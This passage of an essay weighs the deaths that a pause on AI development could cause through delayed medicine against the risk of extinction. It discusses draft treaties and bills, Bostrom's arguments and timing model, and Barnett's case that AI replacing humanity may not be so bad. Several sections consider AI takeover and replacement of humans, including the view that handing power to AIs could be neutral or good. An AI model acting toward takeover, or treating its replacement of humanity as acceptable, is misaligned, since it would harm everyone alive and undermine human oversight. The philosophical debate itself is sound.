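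Specialized systems can be dangerous too. A model that understood viral genomes as well as GPT-4 understands language might help someone design a pandemic virus. An exemption for medical AI would therefore need its own safety checks, which would delay some of the medical advances it was meant to protect.

General-purpose models that are broader than AlphaFold but short of superintelligence already propose laboratory experiments and design proteins, and biologists have hardly begun to use them. A pause that left these models running would delay only the extra progress that stronger models would bring. That could still be most of the total progress if Amodei is right about what a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners could do.

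### What current proposals would leave running

The most detailed plan for a halt would still allow some AI work on medicine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. It would ban training an AI with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Training runs using between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no permission.

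The ban would apply to training that uses less computation than many existing models took. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models but could use no more than 10^23 operations to train them further, for example to make them better at biology.

The draft would also let the treaty's technical body make exceptions for "medical technology", even for training runs large enough to be banned. The biotechnology company EvolutionaryScale used slightly more than 10^24 operations to train the largest version of its protein model ESM3 in 2024, so a similar model would need an exception. The body's director would have to consider the project safe, and either the United States or China could veto it. A protein model might well be approved, but a general agent that could do a biologist's whole job probably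 would not be, because the treaty's purpose is to prevent more capable general AI.

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up beneficial AI capabilities, and they think the halt might have to last for decades. Twenty years at 65 million deaths a year comes to 1.3 billion deaths, or 260 million after applying the shares of one half and 0.4. Neither number is reliable over such a long period, because human researchers would find many of the cures themselves, which lowers the count, and yearly deaths would rise, which increases it.

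In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a stricter ban, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in September 2026. Its official summary contains no exemption for medicine. The bill would pause "advanced AI" until a new federal agency had written safety rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy their most advanced systems, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The effect on medical progress would depend largely on how long the agency took and whether it counted biology models as advanced AI.

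The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines unusually broadly as any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a wide range of tasks. Amodei's "powerful AI" would clearly qualify, so the bill would outlaw the kind of system he expects to transform medicine. A permanent ban has no fixed length to put into the formula. If such a system would have prevented deaths that nothing else could, the extra deaths would continue for as long as the ban did.

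An earlier proposal would have affected both specialized and general AI. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) to stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Its central sentence, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, applies to "all new AI data center projects", whatever the computers would be used for. Existing data centers could keep running both kinds of AI, so medical research would continue, but researchers would have to compete with everyone else for the computers.

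Amodei asks only for a slowdown, in which progress "will still seem fast". To use the formula for a slowdown, one has to convert it into years of delay. If AI improved at half its normal speed for four years, it would end up two years behind. If this delayed medicine by the full two years, and AI medicine would have prevented half of the 65 million deaths each year, the slowdown would cause 65 million extra deaths. The delay to medicine would probably be shorter, because biologists would still get somewhat better models every few months.

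The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. He quotes Amodei's view that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because AI's benefits are so great. A pause on AI research would not by itself stop biologists from using existing models. But unless those models were good enough for most of the medical work, a pause of many years would cause several times as many deaths as the two-year delay in the example above.

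### When the delay is longer than the pause

All these counts assume that AI development would resume where it left off. The blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, doubts that it would. Recent progress has depended on companies spending more and more money, and investors are easily frightened. If a pause scared them away, they might not return when it ended, and AI would then improve only as fast as computer chips did. A five-year pause followed by five years of scarce funding could set AI back by ten years and double the number of deaths.

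This could happen, but the delay could also be shorter than the pause. If factories kept making chips and researchers kept having ideas during the pause, companies could train much larger models as soon as it ended and quickly make up some of the lost time. The draft treaty would deliberately prevent some of this catching up by restricting research on better training methods. A short pause with a fixed end date would probably frighten investors less than one that lasted until governments agreed that AI was safe. Nobody has tried either kind of pause on this scale, so the length of a pause is only a rough guide to the length of the delay.

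### How much risk a delay has to remove

The break-even risk reduction is how much a delay must lower the probability of catastrophe to do as much good as harm. Like the death counts above, the calculations below are illustrative. They include only people alive today.

INED's *All countries*, a table from the French national institute for population studies, puts the world's population at 8.3 billion. If AI would have prevented all 63 million deaths a year, and every death counts equally, a one-year delay would break even if it reduced the risk of human extinction by about 0.76 percentage points. The researcher who argued with Barnett accepted a similar threshold, about one percentage point per year of delay, for anyone who gives no weight to future lives.

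The break-even reduction is slightly smaller if AI is dangerous, because a delay causes extra deaths only if the launch would have gone well. If AI had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, there would be a one in five chance that the people who died during the delay would have died anyway. The break-even reduction would then be about 0.61 percentage points instead of 0.76.

The reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay falls much further if we count years of life instead of deaths. People who die in an ordinary year are mostly old or ill, whereas extinction would also kill the young and healthy. Suppose people who die because of the delay lose 10 years of life on average, and people who die in an extinction lose 40. A year's delay would then take 630 million years of life and extinction would take 332 billion, so reducing the risk by about 0.2 percentage points would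 be enough.

Ten years may be too low for now, since many people in poor countries still die young, so the table also gives the result for 20 years. Ten years should become more realistic as the world ages. According to Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024), people aged 80 or over accounted for 17 percent of deaths in 1995 and will account for more than half by the late 2050s. The last column uses the earlier assumptions that AI medicine prevents half of deaths and that each year of delay to AI delays that medicine by 0.4 years.

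| What counts | Reduction needed per year of delay, if AI would prevent all deaths | With shares of one half and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Every death equally | 0.76 points | 0.15 points |
| Years of life, 20 lost per death from delay | 0.38 points | 0.08 points |
| Years of life, 10 lost per death from delay | 0.19 points | 0.04 points |

These differences are big enough to reverse one of Barnett's conclusions. He rejected a two-year pause that lowered the risk by one percentage point. With the shares of one half and 0.4, a two-year pause would need to lower the risk by only 0.3 points, so his would easily be worth it. His ten-year pause would still not be worth it if every death counted equally, because it would cause 136 million deaths (1.6 percent of humanity) to lower the risk by one point. It would be worth it if the people who died during it lost only 10 years of life each.

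Barnett could fairly reply that he expects AI to stop aging, which would change several of the numbers in the table together. If medicine could stop aging, an 80-year-old who died just before it arrived would lose about as many years as a 20-year-old who died in an extinction, perhaps more than a thousand each. Counting years of life would then give the same answer as counting deaths. AI would also prevent far more than half of deaths. Together, these changes would bring the threshold back to about 0.76 points, or about 0.3 if each year of delay to AI set medicine back by only 0.4 years. So anyone who uses the low thresholds in the table has to assume that AI will cure diseases but do little to slow aging.

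Counting only deaths also leaves out the extra years of life that a delay gives people, even if it does nothing for safety. A commenter on *guys i might be an e acc*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, imagines a ten-year pause that only postpones inevitable human extinction. Counted in deaths alone, the pause causes about 600 million extra deaths and has no benefit. But everyone else gets ten more years, or about 80 billion years of life in total. Another commenter would still choose the earlier extinction, because waiting would mean that more people lived to experience it, though most people would surely prefer the ten years.

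Even when extinction is only a possibility, a delay can save more years of life than it loses. If launching AI would have killed everyone, a one-year delay gives people about 8.3 billion more years of life. If the launch would have gone well, the delay loses 630 million years, assuming each person who dies during it loses 10 years of life. The expected gain is larger than the expected loss if the probability of extinction is above about 7 percent, even if AI becomes no safer during that year. If AI would stop aging and each person who died during the delay lost 1,400 years, the probability would have to be above 91 percent.

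## Does the risk of extinction outweigh any delay?

The break-even figures so far count only the 8.3 billion people alive today. *Astronomical Waste*, a short paper by Bostrom (2003), is the best-known account of how the answer changes if later generations count too. Its first half seems to support speed, because it argues that delaying technology wastes far more lives than the 170,000 lost to death each day.

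### How many lives a delay wastes

Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it, and an advanced civilization could use it to support people. Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he takes to contain about 10^13 stars. If an average star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once. If each person lived for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would mean that 10^23 fewer people ever live. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

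This is his cautious estimate. A second assumes that computers could run human minds. Bostrom estimates that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain performs 10^17. Each star could then run 10^25 minds, and every second of delay would lose about 10^29 lives. He thinks the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge.

The lives lost in this kind of waste are ones that never begin, and they count as a loss only on the impersonal view. Bostrom writes mainly for utilitarians who want to maximize total well-being. For them, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity, so it seems they should speed up technology as much as they can.

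Bostrom then rejects this conclusion, because humanity could also fail to settle the stars at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that anyone today could cause or prevent last for years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. He concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, and that the utilitarian's goal can be simplified to "Minimize existential risk!"

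### Where the 10 million years comes from

Suppose the resources last a billion years and support the same number of people throughout. A one-year delay then loses a billionth of the future. One percentage point of extinction risk loses a hundredth of it on average, the same loss as 10 million years of delay. Bostrom says "over" 10 million because galaxies last longer than a billion years.

This calculation gives the same answer for ten trillion lives per second as for 10^29 because the number of people cancels out, so doubts about simulated minds don't affect it. The case for safety doesn't depend on settling space either. If humans stayed on Earth for another million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts, and 100 million were born each year, there would be 100 trillion future people. A one-year delay that led to 63 million deaths would then save as many lives as it lost,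 in expectation, if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.00006 percentage points, compared with 0.76 points if only living people count.

The calculation is much more sensitive to anything that makes the future lose value while humanity waits, such as a discount rate. Bostrom says his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but it can't hold at the rates economists normally use. At 3 percent a year, postponing the future by one year makes it worth about 3 percent less, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies a delay of only four months.

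Other dangers to humanity have the same effect. If something other than AI had a 0.1 percent chance of wiping everyone out each year, and superintelligence would end that danger, each year of delay would lose, on average, 0.1 percent of the future.

| Share of the future lost per year of waiting | Delay worth accepting to remove one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|
| One billionth | 10 million years |
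| 0.001 percent | 1,000 years |
| 0.1 percent | 10 years |
| 1 percent | 1 year |
| 3 percent | 4 months |

McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a delay gives researchers more time to make superintelligence safe, but also leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers that superintelligence could reduce, like synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology. Whether to delay therefore depends on the total risk, which delay tends to reduce when AI makes up a large part of it.

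A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom summarizes in his 2026 paper, turns this into a rule that AI should be launched once the proportional gain in safety from waiting has fallen to the level of the background risk. If a launch has a 90 percent chance of going well and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, another year is worth waiting only if it raises that chance above about 90.09 percent. So even people who give future generations full weight have a reason not to wait forever, mainly the danger that humanity dies out in the meantime. For them, the deaths of individual people during the delay barely affect when to launch.

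### What changes if only living people count

The 2003 paper also considers a utilitarian who holds the person-affecting view, and here Bostrom gives two answers.

If nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit from space settlement, extinction would shorten the lives of the (then) six billion people by about 40 years on average. Bostrom calls this a very large disaster, but roughly of the same order as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but wouldn't automatically take priority over everything else, and the best use of someone's effort would depend on where they could help most.

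The second answer is that some people alive today might live that long if medicine learns to stop aging. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below about 1 percent, given how often technological forecasts have been wrong. He notes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money, so astronomical wealth might add little to such a person's life. But future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, and extra years and abilities might not lose their value as quickly as extra money does. If they don't, even a small chance of billions of good years would be worth a great deal.

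On these assumptions, extinction is terrible for living people because it would end their chance of such a life. Dying of old age a year before the medical breakthroughs arrive is also terrible for them, even if humanity survives. Bostrom says a person-affecting utilitarian should therefore emphasize speed, and balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age. A utilitarian who counts everyone should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed.

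In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström finds the 2026 paper's focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. The emphasis has changed, but the paper develops a case that Bostrom had already sketched in 2003. He has not withdrawn the older argument either. He also planned to analyze the timing of superintelligence from the impersonal view, but says he left that for future work that "might never get done".

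### How writers on AI risk use the argument

In 2023 a group of AI safety researchers argued that extinction could lose humanity the whole cosmos. They were answering some accelerationists who say that, because the universe is expanding, every year of delay puts another galaxy out of reach. The researchers are right even on the accelerationists' own terms, because one galaxy a year is a tiny fraction of the billions still within reach.

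They also proposed developing AI slowly until the existential risk was negligible, for example below 0.001 percent per century. But Bostrom's arithmetic would still justify a delay of 10,000 years to remove the last 0.001 percent, because a billion years are at stake. One participant in a 2026 forum discussion guessed that the chance of human extinction in the next ten years was one in ten million. By the same arithmetic, removing even that risk would be worth a century's delay. Anyone who wants to end the delay sooner has to appeal to other dangers, discounting, or the interests of people alive today.

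Some people who fear AI think their case holds even without counting future generations. In a 2025 online argument about whether it is wrong to work for an AI company, one participant compared the 8 million people tobacco kills each year with the 8 billion superintelligence could kill. Another objected that extinction is much worse than 8 billion deaths. A third asked why this mattered, since if extinction were likely enough, 8 billion deaths would already outweigh the lives AI medicine could save.

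The person who had objected replied that the case would then be far less obvious. About half of the people alive today will be dead in 30 years, and about 86 percent in 50. If making AI safe took 50 years, someone who cared only about people alive today should rush ahead even at a fairly high risk. He also criticized the rule that a year's delay must lower the risk by at least one percentage point. A society that accepted a 1 percent chance of extinction every year to get technology sooner would have a 63 percent chance of dying out within a century.

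This last argument is weaker than it looks because, as another participant pointed out, people who want to live for a thousand years wouldn't keep taking such gambles, and launching superintelligence may be the only one of this size they ever need to take. A rule can make sense for a single decision even if applying it every year would be disastrous. The same participant thought a delay of around ten years could be worthwhile even if only people alive today count, especially if controlled AI systems reduced deaths in the meantime. So the moral importance of future generations makes the most difference for very long pauses and for people who think the risk is low.

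### Would the future be empty without humans?

Matthew Barnett, who estimated that a ten-year pause would kill 680 million people, accepts Bostrom's reasoning for an asteroid that would leave Earth lifeless. But in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he argues that it doesn't apply to AI. An AI that killed everyone would presumably survive, and it could build its own civilization and settle the galaxies that humans would have settled. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people it killed, but not the loss of all future life.

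If he is right, we are back to comparing eight billion lives with the deaths a delay would cause. Even then, Barnett would gladly accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points.

One reply is that there might be no AI civilization to replace humanity. Toby Tremlett points out that people could use AI to make a biological weapon that kills everyone before AI systems can keep themselves running. The power plants would then fail and the computers would stop, so AI wouldn't replace us. Tremlett thinks such a weapon is unlikely to kill literally everyone, though.

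Another reply is that a civilization of machines might contain nobody whose life goes well. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that superintelligence won't necessarily be conscious in the ways that matter. Dylan Richardson suggests that AI minds could be much stranger than ours, with brief experiences that end when a task ends, or mostly painful ones. Barnett thinks doubts about AI consciousness wrongly treat biology as special. That is a good answer to someone who believes no computer could be conscious, but people who think some computers could be may still doubt that the particular system that took over would be, or that it would care whether its successors were happy.

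David Denkenberger objected more generally that replacement is only a local disaster if the AI future would be almost exactly as good as the human one. He argued that so much is at stake that a difference of one part in a billion would matter more than anything that happens to the present generation. Barnett answered that this assumes preventing an AI takeover now would keep humans in control for billions of years. If humans would lose control later anyway, preventing a takeover now would gain them very little time on a cosmic scale. Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control eventually, but said that even a very small chance of keeping it leaves the stakes astronomical.

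Denkenberger has the stronger argument about the size of the stakes. Suppose human control has only a 1 percent chance of lasting, and an AI future would be half as good as a human one. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point would then preserve 0.005 percent of the future's value on average, which is still worth a delay of 50,000 years if the future lasts a billion years.

But the size of the stakes doesn't determine which future is better. If an AI civilization would be happier than ours, then by the same arithmetic we should let it take over. Barnett thinks we know too little to assume that either would be better, so we should suspend judgment. We have some reasons to expect the AI future to be worse. An AI willing to kill eight billion people to get its way would care little about the welfare of others. Humans who stayed in control could also create AI successors later,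 once they understood which kinds of minds could live good lives, but extinct humans could not undo a bad replacement. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves support one day building minds that surpass humanity. Barnett is right that extinction by AI differs from extinction by asteroid, but his objection makes the loss smaller and less certain without showing that it is zero.

### Is it prejudiced to prefer a human future?

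Barnett suspects that many people who want to delay AI are really defending their own species. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett writes that favoring human values over AI values is "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial moral perspective. Utilitarians have long held that suffering matters equally whoever suffers, and many apply this to animals. If AIs can have experiences or preferences, a utilitarian should count theirs too.

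Barnett compares replacement by AI with one generation succeeding another. Everyone alive today will die and leave the world to people who don't yet exist and who may reject our values. We don't usually think this makes the future worthless, and Barnett asks why it should be so much worse if the successors are machines. He thinks it would be wrong for AIs to seize power by force, but good or at least neutral for humans to hand it over gradually through law and trade.

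Barnett's critics reply that they care about traits such as love, curiosity and fairness, not about human DNA. Children usually inherit many of these traits from their parents through genes and culture, but an AI might inherit none of them, even if it learned to describe them all. The critics also note that many people who worry about the far future would be happy for it to contain digital copies of human minds, which have no DNA. Barnett answers that this only widens the favored group to include copies of humans. But preferring loving, curious minds isn't a prejudice against machines if a machine with those traits would satisfy the preference.

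Another reply is that most people alive today would be horrified if humanity died out, even painlessly, and that a utilitarian who cares about satisfying preferences has to count their preference against extinction. Barnett grants that people have some preference of this kind but doubts that it is strong enough to outweigh their wish to stay alive and keep their parents alive. He points to falling birth rates and to how little people save for distant descendants. He also cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

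This evidence is mixed. People may save little for the distant future because they don't expect their savings to affect whether humanity survives. And more of Schubert's participants judged extinction uniquely bad when asked to consider its long-term consequences, which are the whole basis of Bostrom's argument.

Barnett also asks us to compare two futures. In the first, everyone alive enjoys a century of utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens inherit the Earth. In the second, everyone has two years of misery and dies in pain, but new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first, and he is probably right. But the first is so much better for everyone alive that people could choose it while still caring a lot about humanity's survival. To find out how much they care, we would have to ask how many years of their own lives they would give up to ensure that humanity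 survives.

So the charge of prejudice applies to people who would favor humans over equally conscious, kind and happy machines just for being human, but not to people who doubt that the machines would have those qualities. Their disagreement depends on what kind of AI would replace us, an empirical question that nobody can yet answer.

### Can anyone predict effects over billions of years?

Barnett's remaining objection is that we can't reliably predict effects on the far future. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over the next 20 or 30 years, even with plenty of data. Nobody would accept a devastating war today because of a calculation that it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years. Barnett thinks we should likewise base AI policy on consequences we can predict, such as faster medical progress. Anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the far future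 would have to show that the delay has a permanent effect.

Extinction is unusual because its main effect is easy to predict. The effects of a housing policy fade or mix with the effects of later decisions, but if everyone died tomorrow, there would still be no humans in a million years, whatever else happened. Charlie Guthmann adds that some long-run questions are much easier to answer than others. Someone who had never seen a rainforest could guess that its animals ate and drank, though not which animals lived there. Likewise, an observer five million years ago who knew that humans were coming might have predicted that they would dominate chimpanzees, even without being able to foresee cities.

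This answers the objection for extinction itself, but not necessarily for a delay. A delay benefits the far future only if it makes the eventual launch safer or makes it more likely that humanity never launches a dangerous system. If it only moved the same catastrophe from 2030 to 2035, it would have no lasting effect. It would also do little for the far future if humanity was likely to die out soon afterwards for some other reason. The lost future would then be thousands of years long rather than billions, so avoiding extinction now would be worth much less.

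Philosophers use "cluelessness" for the problem of having to act without knowing whether our long-run effects will be good or bad overall. In response, Kollin and colleagues proposed in 2025 that we set aside the people for whom we can't tell which choice is better, and add up the effects on everyone else. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) discusses this proposal. Applied to AI, it might lead to something like Barnett's position, but only if we had no idea whether a delay would be better for future people. The effects on living people would then decide the matter. But someone who thinks a delay is more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it would have no reason to leave future people out.

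Guthmann also points out that the harms and the cures are both uncertain, so Barnett can't treat the harms of AI as unknowable and its cures as guaranteed. The cures are somewhat easier to forecast because they are nearer in time, but they depend on a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### Giving future people a small weight

Even if none of these objections succeeds, many people dislike the argument's conclusion. Barnett calls it "a ghastly moral stance" because 10^23 possible people will outweigh the eight billion who exist, whatever happens to them. A natural compromise is to give each future life much less weight than a present one.

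The table shows how much a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to break even at different weights. It assumes, as before, that AI would prevent all 63 million deaths a year and that every death counts equally. The middle column uses the 100 trillion people who might live on Earth over the next million years. The last column uses Bostrom's cautious estimate for the supercluster, about 10^30 lives over a billion years, and also counts the future lives lost by starting late.

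| Weight of a future life | Humans stay on Earth for a million years | Humans settle the supercluster for a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 points | 0.76 points |
| One millionth | 0.75 points | 0.0000001 points |
| One ten-thousandth | 0.34 points | 0.0000001 points |
| One hundredth | 0.006 points | 0.0000001 points |
| Full | 0.00006 points | 0.0000001 points |

If humanity stays on Earth, future people hardly affect the decision when each of their lives counts for one millionth of a present one, but they dominate it at one hundredth. If humanity settles the supercluster, even a weight of one millionth gives the same answer as full weight. To bring the threshold back to 0.34 points, each future life would have to count for about 10^-20 of a present one, and it is hard to think of a principle that would justify exactly that number.

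Another approach is to give future people a fixed total weight, however many there are, so that they matter without outweighing everything else. Suppose all future generations together count as much as everyone alive today. Extinction is then twice as bad as eight billion deaths, and a one-year delay has to lower the risk by 0.38 percentage points to be worthwhile. Unlike adding up lives, this approach gives a future of 10^30 people no more weight than one of 100 trillion. But it may be closer to how people think when they say they care about both their grandchildren's world and their parents' health.

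If future generations are given a fixed weight, the size of that weight can decide whether a pause is worthwhile. Barnett rejects a ten-year delay that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Using his figure of 680 million deaths, the delay would need to lower the risk by about 4.1 points if future generations together counted as much as everyone alive today, so he would still be right to reject it. If they counted ten times as much, a reduction of about 0.74 points would be enough, and the delay would be worthwhile.

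## How long should people alive today want to wait?

If future generations got no weight, the only question would be what is best for people already alive. Bostrom tries to answer it in his February 2026 working paper. He doesn't argue that this narrow view is correct, but he told a critic that it might be one part of a better and more complicated view, so its implications are worth knowing.

Bostrom models the heart patient's choice using numbers for how dangerous the operation is today, how fast surgeons are improving, how likely the disease is to kill the patient in the meantime, how long and how good life would be afterwards, and how the patient feels about risk. Whether anyone may choose such an operation for all of humanity is a separate question. He uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence" without defining either precisely, because he thinks his argument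 doesn't depend on the difference.

### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. He gets this by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. After a successful launch, people would stop aging and have about 1,400 years left. A failed launch would kill everyone immediately.

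If the probability of catastrophe is x, launching gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as x is below 97 percent.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI would stop aging. If AI added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk was below 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would be 67 percent.

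In the PDF of the paper on his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that we would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the LessWrong copy, which is also version 1.0, he writes "becomes plausible" instead. "Plausible" is the better word, since the conclusion holds only with either a cure for aging or a fairly low risk.

The 97 percent figure is based on average life expectancy, which can rise even if nearly everyone loses years of life. A launch that killed 97 percent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years would produce an average of 42 years, so by this measure it would be better than never launching. When a reader raised this, Bostrom answered that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The model shows only when life expectancy goes up, not how the extra years are distributed.

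It also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Some readers objected that a powerful AI, or the people controlling it, might keep others alive in misery. If every failed launch led to 1,400 years that were as bad as the years after a successful launch would be good, the limit would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent. This assumption is extreme, but it shows that the worst outcomes don't have to be very likely to affect the answer.

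The biggest problem with comparing AI now to no AI is that people could also choose to build it later. A patient might accept a 90 percent risk of dying in surgery today if the only alternative were no surgery. That patient should still wait a year if a much better surgeon will be available by then.

### When should people launch?

Bostrom's timing model adds the option of waiting. It needs four numbers:

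- m₀, the mortality hazard before the launch, which is 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year.
- m₁, the hazard after a successful launch, which is 1/1400, or about 0.07 percent a year.
- p₀, the catastrophe probability if people launched today.
- r, the rate at which safety research lowers that probability.

After t years of waiting, the probability of catastrophe has fallen from p₀ to p₀e^(−rt). If it starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, it is 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two. In that case, r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

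A person's life expectancy if the launch happens after t years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part is the years the person can expect to live before the launch. The second part is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

To find the best date, compare the gain and the loss from waiting a little longer. Call the current catastrophe probability p. Another year of waiting lowers the risk by about r × p. It also gives people a year of ordinary life, which is worth 1/1400 of the prize, or m₁. But a fraction m₀ of people die during that year, and of these a fraction 1 − p would have survived the launch. People should stop waiting when the gain has fallen to the level of the loss:

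r × p + m₁ = m₀ × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the risk at which they should launch:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The best launch date, t*, is when the risk has fallen to that level:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk is already below that level, they should launch at once.

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people should wait 9.4 years and launch when it reaches 18.6 percent. About 21 percent of them would die during the wait, but each person's chance of reaching the long life would rise from 50 percent to 64 percent, and life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. If the risk falls by 50 percent a year instead, they should wait only 3.9 years and launch at 3.4 percent.

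The starting risk, p₀, does not appear in the formula for the risk at launch. If safety improves by 10 percent a year, people should launch when the risk falls to 18.6 percent, whether it started at 50 percent or 99 percent. Starting at 99 percent only lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 15.9. If researchers suddenly halved the starting risk from 50 percent to 25, people following the formula would launch 6.6 years sooner, still at a risk of 18.6 percent.

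The table shows the result for several rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
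| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(For a starting risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years. His formula gives 31.4, so the table probably contains a copying error.)

The waits are short when safety improves very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it hardly improves at all, because waiting achieves little. They are longest in between. The third row is the hardest to accept. If safety research lowers the risk by only 1 percent a year, people facing a 50 percent chance of extinction should launch immediately, because after 14 years the risk would still be 43 percent and 30 percent of them would have died of other causes.

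*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a much more cautious rule for humanity as a whole, because it counts only the background risk to civilization. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year and safety improves by 10 percent a year, humanity should delay the launch until the probability of catastrophe falls to about 0.9 percent. An individual in Bostrom's model faces a danger 25 times as high, and so should accept a launch about 20 times as risky. Binder also concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity. He worried that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always make the world safer.

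The 1,400-year figure, which some readers called arbitrary, hardly affects the timing. With a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the formula gives a wait of 9.1 years if people would live forever after the launch and 11.2 years if they would live for 200 years. But if AI added only 20 years to people's lives, they should wait 19.5 years and launch when the risk has fallen to 6.4 percent. So the case for a fairly early launch holds even if people wouldn't live for a thousand years, but only if AI would do much more than cure a few diseases.

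Slow clinical trials barely change the best time to launch either. If treatments took 8.4 years to reach patients after launch, the best wait would still be 9.4 years.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table uses the example in which the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

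| What the model includes | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
| Life twice as good after the launch | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| Extra years lose value as life gets longer | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

Discounting future years of life favors a later launch because most of the years AI would add are centuries away. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts for about 33 years, and one of 40 years counts for about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much. In the launch-or-never model, this alone would lower the highest acceptable risk from 97 percent to 44 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, people who don't discount should launch at once, but people who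 discount at 3 percent should wait 29 years.

A better life after the launch favors launching sooner, because each year of waiting is a year of the worse life. But even if life after the launch were infinitely better, people in the example should still wait about 3.6 years. Only the chance of reaching the better life would then matter, and a short wait improves that chance.

A higher discount rate can shorten the wait people want if life after the launch would be good enough, because impatient people want that better life sooner. In the example, raising the rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life would be no better than now. If life would be twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

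The last row deals with risk aversion. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them on the spot, even though their life expectancy would stay the same. Bostrom explains this by assuming that extra years lose value as life gets longer. If x is the number of years, after adjusting for quality and discounting, its value is

u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

When γ (gamma) is zero, every year of life counts the same. People with a higher γ are more cautious. Bostrom uses 0.26, which he takes from studies of how people value longer and shorter lives. With that γ and no discounting, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years, compared with 35 times when γ is zero.

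A γ of 0.26 still implies a high tolerance for risk. Someone with that value would turn down the coin flip but would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for a 60 percent chance of doubling their remaining life. Many people would surely refuse. Bostrom also tries 0.35, the top of the range he takes from these studies, which lengthens the wait only from 8.4 to 9.0 years. Risk aversion within his range therefore has little effect on the wait, but he doesn't test the much stronger aversion that some people probably have.

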